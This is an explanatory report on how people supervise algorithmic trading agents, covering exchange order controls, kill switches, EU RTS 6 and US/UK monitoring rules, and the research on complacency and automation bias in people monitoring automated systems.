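# Human Monitoring of Algorithmic Trading Agents: Duties, Alert Thresholds and Supervision

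## What a supervisor of trading algorithms does

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of financial instruments in which software decides at least one part of each order: whether to trade, when, at what price or in what quantity. A trading agent is software that makes any of these decisions, whether it follows fixed rules, learns from data or uses a language model. A program is not a trading agent if it only forwards finished orders to an exchange, or only alerts a trader to an opportunity and leaves the trader to place the order by hand. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, makes the same distinction in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) and says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

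Traders dealt face to face for centuries. Screens replaced the London trading floor after the deregulation of 1986, and software then took over much of the dealing. By 2013, when Baxter and Cartlidge compared fast electronic trading with aviation in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, human traders were mainly setting strategies and monitoring how the software carried them out. In this report, a supervisor is a person with a duty to watch trading agents in real time and intervene when they misbehave. Good agents rarely misbehave, so the supervisor spends most of the day watching systems that are working properly, often while doing other work.

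### One order, from instruction to exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 500,000 shares in a company whose shares trade at €20. The order's notional value, the total market value of its securities, is €10 million. If the broker sent the whole order to the exchange at once, it would buy all the shares on offer near €20 and then keep buying at higher prices. The broker's trader therefore gives the order to a trading agent, with instructions to pay no more than €20.40 a share and to finish by the close.

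The agent splits this "parent order" into "child orders", say a thousand of 500 shares each, and chooses when to send each one and at what price. Many such agents buy more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet, so that their purchases stand out less.

Each child order leaves the firm through a gateway, the server that connects the firm to the exchange. Some firms reach the exchange through another broker's systems. At the exchange, the order either trades immediately against a seller's order or waits in the order book until a seller accepts its price or the agent cancels it. The exchange reports each trade back, and the agent subtracts those shares from the quantity it still has to buy. If the subtraction fails, the agent can go on buying long after the fund has all the shares it asked for.

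### Three points at which a control can act

A firm can catch a faulty order before sending it, while the agent is executing it, or after the trade. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which sets the EU's organisational rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires controls at all three points.

Before an order goes out, software compares its size, value and price with preset limits. Some limits are hard blocks, which stop the order and which the individual trader cannot override. Others are soft blocks, which hold the order and show a warning until the trader confirms or cancels it. Suppose a broker sets a soft block at €15 million and a hard block at €50 million. If a trader types an extra zero and orders 5 million shares, worth €100 million, the hard block stops the order. A trader who types 900,000 by mistake has an €18 million order and gets only the warning, which helps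 only if the trader reads it. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. It also says that a limit the trading desk can lift itself is not a hard block, and that traders must not get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

Slicing can get an oversized order past a firm's limits even when nobody is trying to evade them. A child order of 500 shares is worth €10,000 and will pass any sensible limit, even if the parent order is ten times too big. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the parent order as well as to each child, and to check the running total of the children against the quantity originally set. In the example, if the agent's subtraction fails, the running-total check blocks the child order that would take purchases past 500,000 shares.

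FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends order-size limits at the trader, the broker and the exchange, because each has a different risk to contain. Its *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) also recommends that systems refuse any order in an instrument that has no size limit yet. These recommendations are not evidence of how many firms follow them. The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined actual practice in a small sample of ten firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's gateway.

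While the agent is executing, the controls monitor its behaviour over time. A message throttle caps how many orders, changes and cancellations it can send per second. FIA adds that a throttle should never reject a cancellation, because a firm in trouble needs to pull its orders. An execution throttle switches a strategy off after a set number of repetitions, and it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Real-time alerts notify the supervisor of odd behaviour. The supervisor has most to do at this point, because a block prevents only one order, while after an alert the firm may stop the agent in one instrument, in one market or altogether.

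After a trade, the firm compares its own records with a "drop copy", the exchange's near-real-time report of the firm's activity there. Other post-trade controls measure positions and losses against limits. When the first of 1,000 child orders has traded, 999 are still to come, so someone who finds a mismatch within seconds can stop the error before most of the parent order trades. The shares already bought are harder to deal with. According to FIA, exchange rules typically allow the exchange to adjust or cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, within a time limit. If the firm bought too many shares at an ordinary price, the trades would normally stand.

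### Who watches, and what they can do

The trader in charge of an agent is its first supervisor, and usually the only person who knows what the agent should be doing at a given moment. Independent risk staff, who do not report to the trader and have the authority to challenge the trader, also watch the agent's activity. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) describes this role at brokers whose customers trade by algorithm, where risk staff help to set limits, monitor exposure, and can cut off a customer's access when limits are breached. If an agent buys the wrong share in modest amounts, it may stay within every risk limit, and only the trader is likely to notice the mistake. But a trader may also have talked himself into a position that a risk officer would question at once.

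Technical support staff look after the servers, connections and data feeds. They may well be the first to see a fault, because a broken connection appears on their screens before it shows in the firm's profits. But ESMA does not accept an IT function as the independent check because, in its view, IT lacks the powers, tools and procedures to challenge a trader. It also rejects the head of the trading desk, who is not independent of the desk's traders.

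The FCA found that this division of labour was less clear in practice at some of the ten firms. Their inventories of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, or they had not properly documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls. A supervisor at such a firm could see an alert and reasonably assume that somebody else was responsible for it.

Screens differ between firms, but a supervisor can expect to have most of the following. The faults in the right-hand column are invented examples.

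| Display | What it shows | What a fault might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Holdings by agent, trader and firm | 520,000 shares bought on an instruction for 500,000 |
| Profit and loss | Gains and losses at current prices | A small, steady loss from an agent that keeps buying high and selling low |
| Rejected and suspended orders | Orders that a limit or the exchange refused, and orders on hold | Forty rejections in a minute, all for the same reason |
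| Message rates | Orders, changes and cancellations per second | A jump from ten a second to several hundred in a calm market |
| Alerts | Limits close to breach, lost connections, mismatched records | The same soft block, triggered again and again |

No single display is enough. In a rising market, an agent that has bought far too many shares will show a handsome profit.

The mildest thing a supervisor can do is ask the trader, the client or technical support whether the activity is intended. A supervisor can also suspend an agent or an order, resume it when the matter is settled, or cancel orders waiting at the exchange. Resuming an agent deserves as much care as suspending it, because whoever switches it back on is in effect vouching that the fault is gone.

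The kill function is an emergency control that cancels any or all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to a question from the industry, allows the function to be a mixture of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A kill switch, as FIA uses the term, typically also blocks new orders, though it may let through those that reduce risk. If a supervisor cancels a faulty agent's orders but leaves it running, the agent can send new ones. Neither control sells shares that the firm has already bought.

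FIA says firms should use the kill switch only when other actions have failed or are not feasible. It also wants exchanges to offer a separate channel through which firms can see and cancel their orders when their trading connection is down. A major network failure at the firm may disable that channel too. The only mechanical safeguard left is then the exchange's cancel-on-disconnect service, which, for firms that have opted in, tries to cancel waiting orders when the connection drops.

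### Approving and watching

A person can supervise a trading agent in two ways. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, or they can watch the agent act by itself and intervene when something looks wrong. If the supervisor stops paying attention, trading halts under the first arrangement but continues under the second, even if something is wrong.

Most supervision mixes the two. For the pension fund, the trader approved the parent order once, and the agent then sent a thousand child orders without further approval. Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out. In ESMA's view, the rules on algorithmic trading still apply to them because the software has determined what is in the order, though these firms have been tempted to argue otherwise.

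A supervisor can hardly approve every child order at the fast end of the market. Baxter and Cartlidge put the time a person needs to react to a simple light or sound at 150 to 200 milliseconds, and the shortest trade execution times in 2013 at about 10 microseconds. The human reaction takes at least 15,000 times as long, not counting time to think. They conclude that traders can only check such systems at a higher level of abstraction, and possibly after a considerable delay. In practice, this means supervisors watch totals and rates and investigate individual orders later.

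Watching an algorithm trade is also a different task from trading with the help of software. *Exploring Automated Trading*, Li's doctoral dissertation at the University of Waterloo, simulated both tasks. Some participants traded with flexible automation, while others watched an unfamiliar algorithm trade and tried to detect its faults. A trader who has configured an agent is closer to the first group, while a risk officer monitoring other people's agents is closer to the second and has to work out how the agents normally behave before noticing anything abnormal.

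### How checking goes wrong

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual failures warrant, usually while busy with other tasks. For example, a trader is complacent if they have seen an agent miscount its purchases twice this month but still check its position only once an afternoon because clients keep calling. The term does not imply laziness. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices.

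Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. A supervisor shows this bias when they see no alerts, conclude that the order must be going well, and so never compare the shares bought with the client's instruction. The bias can lead to two kinds of error.

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it or the person was not checking. For example, the agent passes 500,000 shares and keeps buying, no alert appears, and the supervisor leaves it running even though the position display shows the excess. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, the firm has suspended an agent because its price feed froze. The monitoring software reports that the feed has recovered, and the supervisor resumes the agent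 even though a second price source on the next screen shows that the feed is still frozen.

Complacency describes how a person checks, while omission and commission describe the errors that may result. Either can occur without the other. The trader whose clients were telephoning may have been complacent and still get through the week without an error, because the agent happened to work. A supervisor who checks as often as anyone could ask may commit an omission error when an alert fails to appear. An investigator who counts only the errors will therefore miss a good deal of poor checking. In real cases the categories are harder to separate, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

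An alert about a real fault is a hit, a fault that raises no alert is a miss, and an alert about normal behavior is a false alarm. Suppose the broker's system raises an alert whenever an agent buys unusually fast. It will catch an agent that has lost count of its purchases, but it will also go off when takeover news raises trading volume across the market and the agent correctly speeds up with it. The firm can raise the speed threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss some of the slower faults.

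Missed faults are hard to count because they leave no entry in the alert log. ESMA expects firms to keep statistics on how often their pre-trade controls trigger. Those figures are useful, but they don't show how many faults the controls missed. A control that triggered three times last month may have caught every fault, or only three out of thirty.

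## What the rules require of monitoring staff

In the EU, the supervisor's duties come mainly from Article 16 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, known in the industry as RTS 6. A desk head checking compliance should start with the article, which is binding and has five short paragraphs. Much of the guidance regulators have since published on such rules is longer and not binding.

### Article 16, paragraph by paragraph

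Paragraph 1 requires the firm to monitor in real time all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading, while it is sending orders to trading venues (exchanges and similar platforms). The monitoring hours therefore depend on when the firm sends orders, not on the staff's working day. If an agent sends its first orders at 7:50 for the opening auction, someone must be monitoring it by then.

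A firm must monitor for "signs of disorderly trading", including across markets and products if it trades in several. Suppose an agent buys shares on one exchange and sells matching futures on another. If the two positions stop offsetting each other, each may still look normal when viewed separately. Article 16 does not list the signs of disorderly trading, so each firm has to decide which patterns should raise an alert.

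Paragraph 2 requires monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm or strategy and either the risk management function or an independent risk control function. The second monitor must therefore be legally independent of the trader, even where a third party does the monitoring. On a plain reading, a risk officer cannot stand in for an absent trader, so another trader has to take charge of the agent.

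Paragraph 3 requires the monitoring staff to respond to operational and regulatory issues "in a timely manner" and to start remedial action where necessary. A junior monitor who sees a fault but has no authority to suspend the agent therefore needs to know whom to call.

Paragraph 4 requires monitoring staff to be reachable at all times by the regulator, the trading venues and, where applicable, the brokers that provide market access and the clearing institutions that guarantee the trades. The firm must also periodically test its communication channels, including its procedures for contact outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

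Paragraph 5 requires real-time alerts that help staff identify unanticipated trading by an algorithm. The system must also raise an alert when an algorithm or a client's order triggers a venue's circuit breaker, an automatic halt after a sharp price move. Alerts must appear within five seconds of "the relevant event". The firm must have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary.

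The five-second limit applies to the alerting system, not to the supervisor's response. If a fault occurs at 10:00:00 and the alert appears at 10:00:04, the system has met its limit, whether the supervisor suspends the agent at 10:00:20 or at 10:03. A regulator might well decide afterwards that three minutes was not timely, but Article 16 does not give desk heads a time limit for the response in advance.

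Even the five-second limit is loose, because Article 16 does not define the "relevant event" from which it is measured. Suppose an agent starts buying slightly too fast at 10:00 and crosses the firm's alert threshold at 10:20. If the relevant event is the crossing of the threshold, an alert at 10:20:03 meets the limit, although the fault began 20 minutes earlier. A firm with a higher threshold would get its alert later and could also claim to have met the limit.

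### Cancelling orders and calculating exposure

Article 12 requires the kill function. ESMA does not require a single button for every system, but a firm that already has a unified system could place one at the top of it, with gradual procedures to limit the risk that a mass cancellation disrupts the market.

A firm with five trading systems may have five switches, so the desk head needs to know who decides to withdraw every order and who operates each switch. The alert must appear within five seconds and the withdrawal must be immediate, but the rules set no time limit for the person who decides what to do in between.

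Article 17 covers controls after the trade, including "continuous" monitoring of the firm's market and credit risk. ESMA's *“Continuous” assessment and monitoring of market and credit risk* (2017) explains that this monitoring need not be in real time. A firm may check its overall risk during the day, at the end of the day or both, as appropriate. It must still be able to calculate its own exposure, and that of each trader and of its clients, in real time if necessary. The firm must also reconcile its records in real time with those of any venue, broker or clearing institution that supplies its data in real time.

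### What ESMA added in 2026

ESMA's supervisory briefing of February 2026 is non-binding, and national regulators do not have to explain why if they depart from it. But ESMA encourages them to use it when they authorise and inspect firms, so a desk head can expect questions based on it. The briefing also restates some duties that are already binding.

ESMA says that firms covered by RTS 6 must have hard blocks, while soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. The trading, risk management and compliance functions should set the hard limits together. Soft blocks should warn the monitoring staff as well as the trader. If an agent triggers soft blocks several times, the monitoring staff should get an alert to look for unusual activity. A colleague who sees ten warnings together may suspect a fault, even if the trader had a good reason to override each one.

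Compliance staff are separate from the two sets of monitors. RTS 6 requires them to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to be in continuous contact with people who know the systems in technical detail. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm is responsible for explaining how AI affects their decisions. ESMA does not say what a sufficient explanation would contain, which could be hard to determine for a firm whose agent uses a large neural network.

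Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Suppose an agent is allowed to take up to 10% of the market's trading volume, and an automatic recalibration raises this limit by 0.2 percentage points every night. Each increase is too small to worry a reviewer, but after 50 trading days the limit is 20%. To catch this, the firm has to compare the current settings with those it last tested, not yesterday's. ESMA's list of changes that may call for a retest also includes retraining a machine learning component and changing an alert trigger. A supervisor who raises an alert threshold because the alerts have become a nuisance may therefore be making a material change.

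ESMA says firms that buy their algorithms from outside suppliers remain fully responsible for compliance and should be able to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent.

The table turns these duties into checks. The checks are suggestions, and the rules do not prescribe them.

| Duty | Source | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff monitor whenever agents send orders | RTS 6, Article 16(1) | Compare the times of the day's first and last orders with the rota |
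| The trader in charge and an independent monitor both watch | Article 16(2) | Pick an agent and a time last week, and name both people |
| Staff respond to problems | Article 16(3) | For each of last month's alerts, find the time of the first human action |
| Regulators, venues and senior staff can reach the monitors | Article 16(4) | Ring the emergency number outside trading hours |
| Alerts appear within five seconds | Article 16(5) | Subtract the time of the event from the time of the alert |
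| One decision withdraws all orders | Article 12 | Rehearse the withdrawal on a test system, with every switch |
| The firm can calculate exposure on demand | Article 17 | Ask for one trader's exposure and time the answer |
| Repeated soft blocks alert the monitors | ESMA's briefing, non-binding | Trigger the same soft block several times on a test system |
| Small recalibrations do not escape testing | ESMA's briefing, non-binding | Compare today's settings with the last tested version |

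### The United States

The main US rule relies more on automatic controls than on human monitoring. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. They must have controls that stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be erroneous. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these systems, so it cannot simply accept a customer's assurance that the customer has its own.

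The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that accompanied the rule, illustrates the risk with an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. At that rate, an alert that took the full five seconds allowed in the EU would appear after 5,000 orders worth $30 million, and each second a person then took to respond would add $6 million. The SEC's remedy is a control that blocks the orders before they reach the exchange.

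The rule requires that "appropriate surveillance personnel" receive immediate reports of executed trades. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule has no equivalent of the EU's five-second limit and does not require a trader and an independent monitor to watch the same algorithm in real time.

Guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, comes closer to Article 16. FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, from 2015, suggests alerts that quickly reveal when an algorithm is producing unintended results, a way to disable the algorithm in a minimal number of steps, and real-time monitoring when a firm deploys new code. It also suggests a basic description of each algorithm, so that supervisory staff can understand its intended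 function without first having to read the code. That would help a risk officer judge whether a burst of orders is a fault or the strategy working as planned. FINRA presents these as suggested practices and warns that adopting them does not necessarily meet a firm's obligations.

For soft blocks, the American advice goes further than ESMA's recommendation that dismissing a warning require an active step. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists as effective practices written steps for handling a blocked order, a recorded reason for releasing it, and a separate review of whether the reasons were appropriate. Such a review could reveal a trader who enters the same reason, such as "client confirmed", forty times a week. The review comes too late to stop a bad order, but it may change how the trader handles the next warning. FINRA also reports that some firms raised a limit temporarily during the day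 without making sure it returned to its earlier value.

US rules also require some of the people behind the algorithms to register. SEC (2016) published FINRA's proposal to register those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic strategies, and those who supervise or direct that work day to day. The SEC approved the rule that year, as FINRA announced in June. Someone who only monitors a finished algorithm's trading would not have to register under this rule, though another registration rule may apply.

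### The United Kingdom

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. FCA's *MiFID RTS 6*, a handbook entry, defines it as the UK version of the 2017 regulation. The UK text of Article 16 still requires two sets of monitors and alerts within five seconds. A desk that trades in London and Paris can therefore use one list of duties for both, although ESMA wrote its briefing for EU regulators and firms.

According to National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*, the FCA proposes to remove short-selling flags from the record-keeping requirements in the UK version of the regulation. This would not change what monitoring staff have to do. The proposal is part of a new regime for reporting transactions, due to start in April 2028, and the consultation closes on 6 November 2026.

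The FCA's 2025 review covered ten firms that trade mainly with their own money. FCA staff read the firms' self-assessments and validation reports, requested data and held meetings. They found that some firms' compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge, while others' knew too little to challenge trading behaviour effectively. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, including compliance training.

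The review also found that some firms had only a few people handling a large volume of alerts in market-abuse surveillance, where staff look for signs of manipulation. This work differs from live monitoring for disorderly trading. The FCA published no figures for alerts per person. Some firms reviewed a random sample of closed alerts. This can catch alerts that an analyst dismissed too readily, but not abuse that never raised an alert.

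After the review, the FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements of compliance or progress. It gave this number in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request, and added that it had sent firms no further data requests since the review. Regulators have imposed heavier penalties after failures in live trading, including fines on Citigroup in the UK and Knight Capital in the United States.

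### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically or too much on its output, known in the Act as automation bias.

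That wording fits a commission error better than an omission error. A supervisor who resumes an agent because the software reports a healthy price feed is relying on an output, but lawyers could dispute whether the same is true of a supervisor who does nothing because no alert has appeared. Article 14 also aims at awareness of automation bias, and a person can understand that bias well and still miss the fault.

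Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and ESMA says that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently among the high-risk uses, though the EU reviews the list every year. A simple agent with fixed rules may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as examples of high-risk uses. A bank could therefore have to oversee its credit-scoring model under Article 14 but not its trading model.

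The high-risk duties do not apply yet in any case. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One duty already applies to trading desks. Since February 2025, organisations that use AI systems have had to take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them. A firm with a machine learning agent could use training under this duty to teach its supervisors about automation bias, though the duty is general.

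### What the rules leave open

None of these rules limits how many agents one person may watch. Article 3 of RTS 6 requires a sufficient number of staff with the necessary skills, and ESMA adds only that monitoring resources may vary with the type of trading, including its volume and the algorithms involved. FINRA suggests periodic reviews of staffing levels for regulatory inquiries and compliance surveillance, but not for live monitoring. One firm could assign eight agents to a risk officer and another eighty, and both could believe they comply. The regulator might decide that the second firm had too few staff, most likely after something had gone wrong.

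The rules also set no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate. A system that raises an alert for only one fault in three meets the only numerical limit in Article 16 if those alerts always come within five seconds. ESMA wants firms to keep indicators of how effective their pre-trade controls are, but it lets them choose the targets. A firm that wanted to show a regulator that its alerts were good enough would have to choose and defend its own standard.

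RTS 6 requires firms to test algorithms before deployment and to check that their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. But firms do not have to prove that their staff notice faults, or test whether a supervisor can handle twice as many alerts. The FCA found that some firms looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Firms could likewise look for faults that supervisors had missed during live monitoring, but Article 16 does not require this.

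Article 16 also does not require monitors to give the task their full attention. The first monitor under the article is the trader in charge, who may be running several strategies and answering clients at the same time.

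## How divided attention leads monitors to miss failures

A trader who answers clients while an agent works through a parent order is doing two jobs at once. Psychologists have studied much the same situation since the early 1990s, often with students and a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. None of the experiments in this section involved trading. Most measured how often people noticed automation failures while doing another task.

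### Watching gauges while flying

The usual starting point is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), which reports two experiments with a total of 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described a study of the same design with 24 adults, including what the participants had to do.

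Each person did three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges with help from an automated system. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge. The system usually caught the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the pointer within four seconds. When the system failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

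For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of faults, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Over the whole session, both groups had an average of four or five failures to catch every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but they also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

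The group with alternating reliability soon did well, and its detection rate was above 80% after 40 minutes, while the rate for the group with constant reliability stayed low. Parasuraman and colleagues report in the 1993 paper that constant reliability led to substantially worse detection after about 20 minutes. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 study. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up with the others.

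Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes did not monitor it significantly better than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way. Automation that keeps changing gives them a reason to stay alert.

The two groups steered and managed fuel equally well, which suggests that the alternating group did not catch more faults by neglecting its other tasks. Participants could also see the faults when they had time to look. According to the 1993 paper, people detected failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only task, whether or not reliability varied.

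These detection rates do not transfer directly to people monitoring trading agents, because a trading desk would not keep an agent that failed twice in ten minutes. The 1992 report describes another test, again with 24 adults, in which software took over one task at a time and occasionally performed it slightly badly, for example by letting the steering target drift. Afterwards, participants reported noticing 50% of these lapses in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Each figure comes from only six people and depends partly on their memory, but these slow lapses resemble an agent trading a little too fast more closely than a pointer jumping off its mark does.

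### When the aid is silent and when it is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction on another six.

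| Events | Average per person, with the aid | Average per person, without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | Not applicable |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

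People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, an omission error, while people without it missed 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%.) The aided group also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, a commission error. Only one person followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

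The unaided participants outperformed the aided ones on the six events the aid missed, though the abstract of the 1999 paper states this result without limiting it to those events. Over all 100 events in the NASA report, the aided group did better by five. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at catching its failures. A desk would need to know what each kind of error costs before deciding whether to accept that trade-off, since one runaway order can cost more than a year of small improvements in execution saves.

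On average, the aided students believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still relied on its announcements to decide when to look. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer. Skitka interprets this last result as showing that the people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlations in the report indicate the opposite. With 39 people, neither correlation is precise, and neither shows what caused the errors.

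A second experiment in the report tested whether training would help. The 144 participants worked alone or in pairs. Those told they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong ones, those told they must check followed 3.31, and those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, but had no effect on omissions. Adding "Verify" to every on-screen instruction did not help, and neither did a second crew member. The result suggests that training supervisors about automation bias, which the EU AI Act's wording encourages, may make them question wrong outputs more often but not help them notice missing alerts.

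In both of Skitka's experiments the aid announced almost everything, so participants could take its silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer automation failures when the workload was high. A false alarm gives people something to check, but after a miss they have to find the fault themselves, with nothing prompting them to look at that display.

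### Why a more reliable system can be monitored worse

In the 1992 experiment, whether the automation caught 56% or 87.5% of the faults made little difference to how well people monitored it. Commercial systems are far more reliable than either. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and did worse on displays that took more mental effort to interpret.

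Trust rose with reliability, and monitoring declined. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on what seem to be the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall. A more reliable system also gives people less practice at recognising a failure, which could hurt their monitoring however much they trust it, so these findings do not establish that trust causes poor monitoring.

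The effect also occurs outside flying. In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants responded to a system's alerts about simulated recordings of a baby's heart rate. One group used a system whose only error was a single wrong alert, and no one in that group rejected the alert.

A supervisor who catches a smaller share of an agent's faults can still miss fewer in total if the agent rarely develops them. Suppose one agent develops 20 faults a year and its supervisor catches 16, while another develops one fault a year and its supervisor has only a 20% chance of catching it. The first agent has four uncaught faults a year, and the second has 0.8, or about one every 15 months. The firm should prefer the second agent, provided its faults are no more expensive, but should also expect the supervisor to miss that agent's next fault.

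### How a run of good days changes what people see

A trader who supervises a new agent while answering a busy telephone can illustrate Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based model, from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

At first the trader compares the agent's purchases with the parent order every few minutes. After two weeks, these checks have taken time without turning up an error, while the telephone calls have brought in business. The trader starts to look at the agent less often, probably without deciding to. How quickly the trader comes to rely on the agent depends partly on the trader's attitude to automation and partly on how dependable the agent proves.

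The trader now knows less about what the agent is doing. As long as the agent works, this does no visible harm, and each quiet day seems to confirm that fewer checks were enough, even though it would have been just as quiet with more. The trader therefore relies on the agent more after each day without a problem. Noticing a failure makes the trader rely on it less and check it more often for a while, but an unnoticed failure has no such effect.

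This account depends on the competing work. The review concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the 1993 finding that people did well when they had only the gauges to watch.

Attention can also weaken without any change in where the trader looks. The trader may still glance at the position display every five minutes, which an eye tracker would record as a check, but see 520,000 shares against an instruction for 500,000 and return to the call without registering the difference. *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested part of this idea by moving the automated gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre. The twelve participants still monitored constant automation poorly and variable automation well. Centring the position display on the trader's screen may be sensible, but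 it would not ensure that the trader takes in the number.

Among people who make commission errors, Skitka distinguishes those who never look for contrary evidence from those who see it but give it less weight than the automated advice. In the earlier example of the frozen price feed, making the second price more prominent would help a supervisor who had not looked at it, but would do little for one who had seen both prices and believed the monitoring software. Even someone who detects an error may not know what to do about it. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, treat detecting, understanding and correcting an error as separate steps.

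Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because they argue it hides the various reasons people miss problems when an alerting system stays silent. They also argue that it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes. For example, if a supervisor missed a fault because two nearly identical agents shared one line on the display, a course on trusting machines less would not address the cause.

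Experts can become complacent too, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome this. That may be because, under the model, practising with a system that works gives people more of the experience that drew their attention away. Bailey and Scerbo's participants did get worse with experience. This explanation does not apply to practice that includes failures. Parasuraman and Manzey also say that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's second experiment, in which even the students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

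### Long watches and rare faults

People get worse at watching over time even when they have no competing work, such as a trader's phone calls. In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand move in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell within the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on people who supervise automation, concludes that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours and treats complacency as an additional problem.

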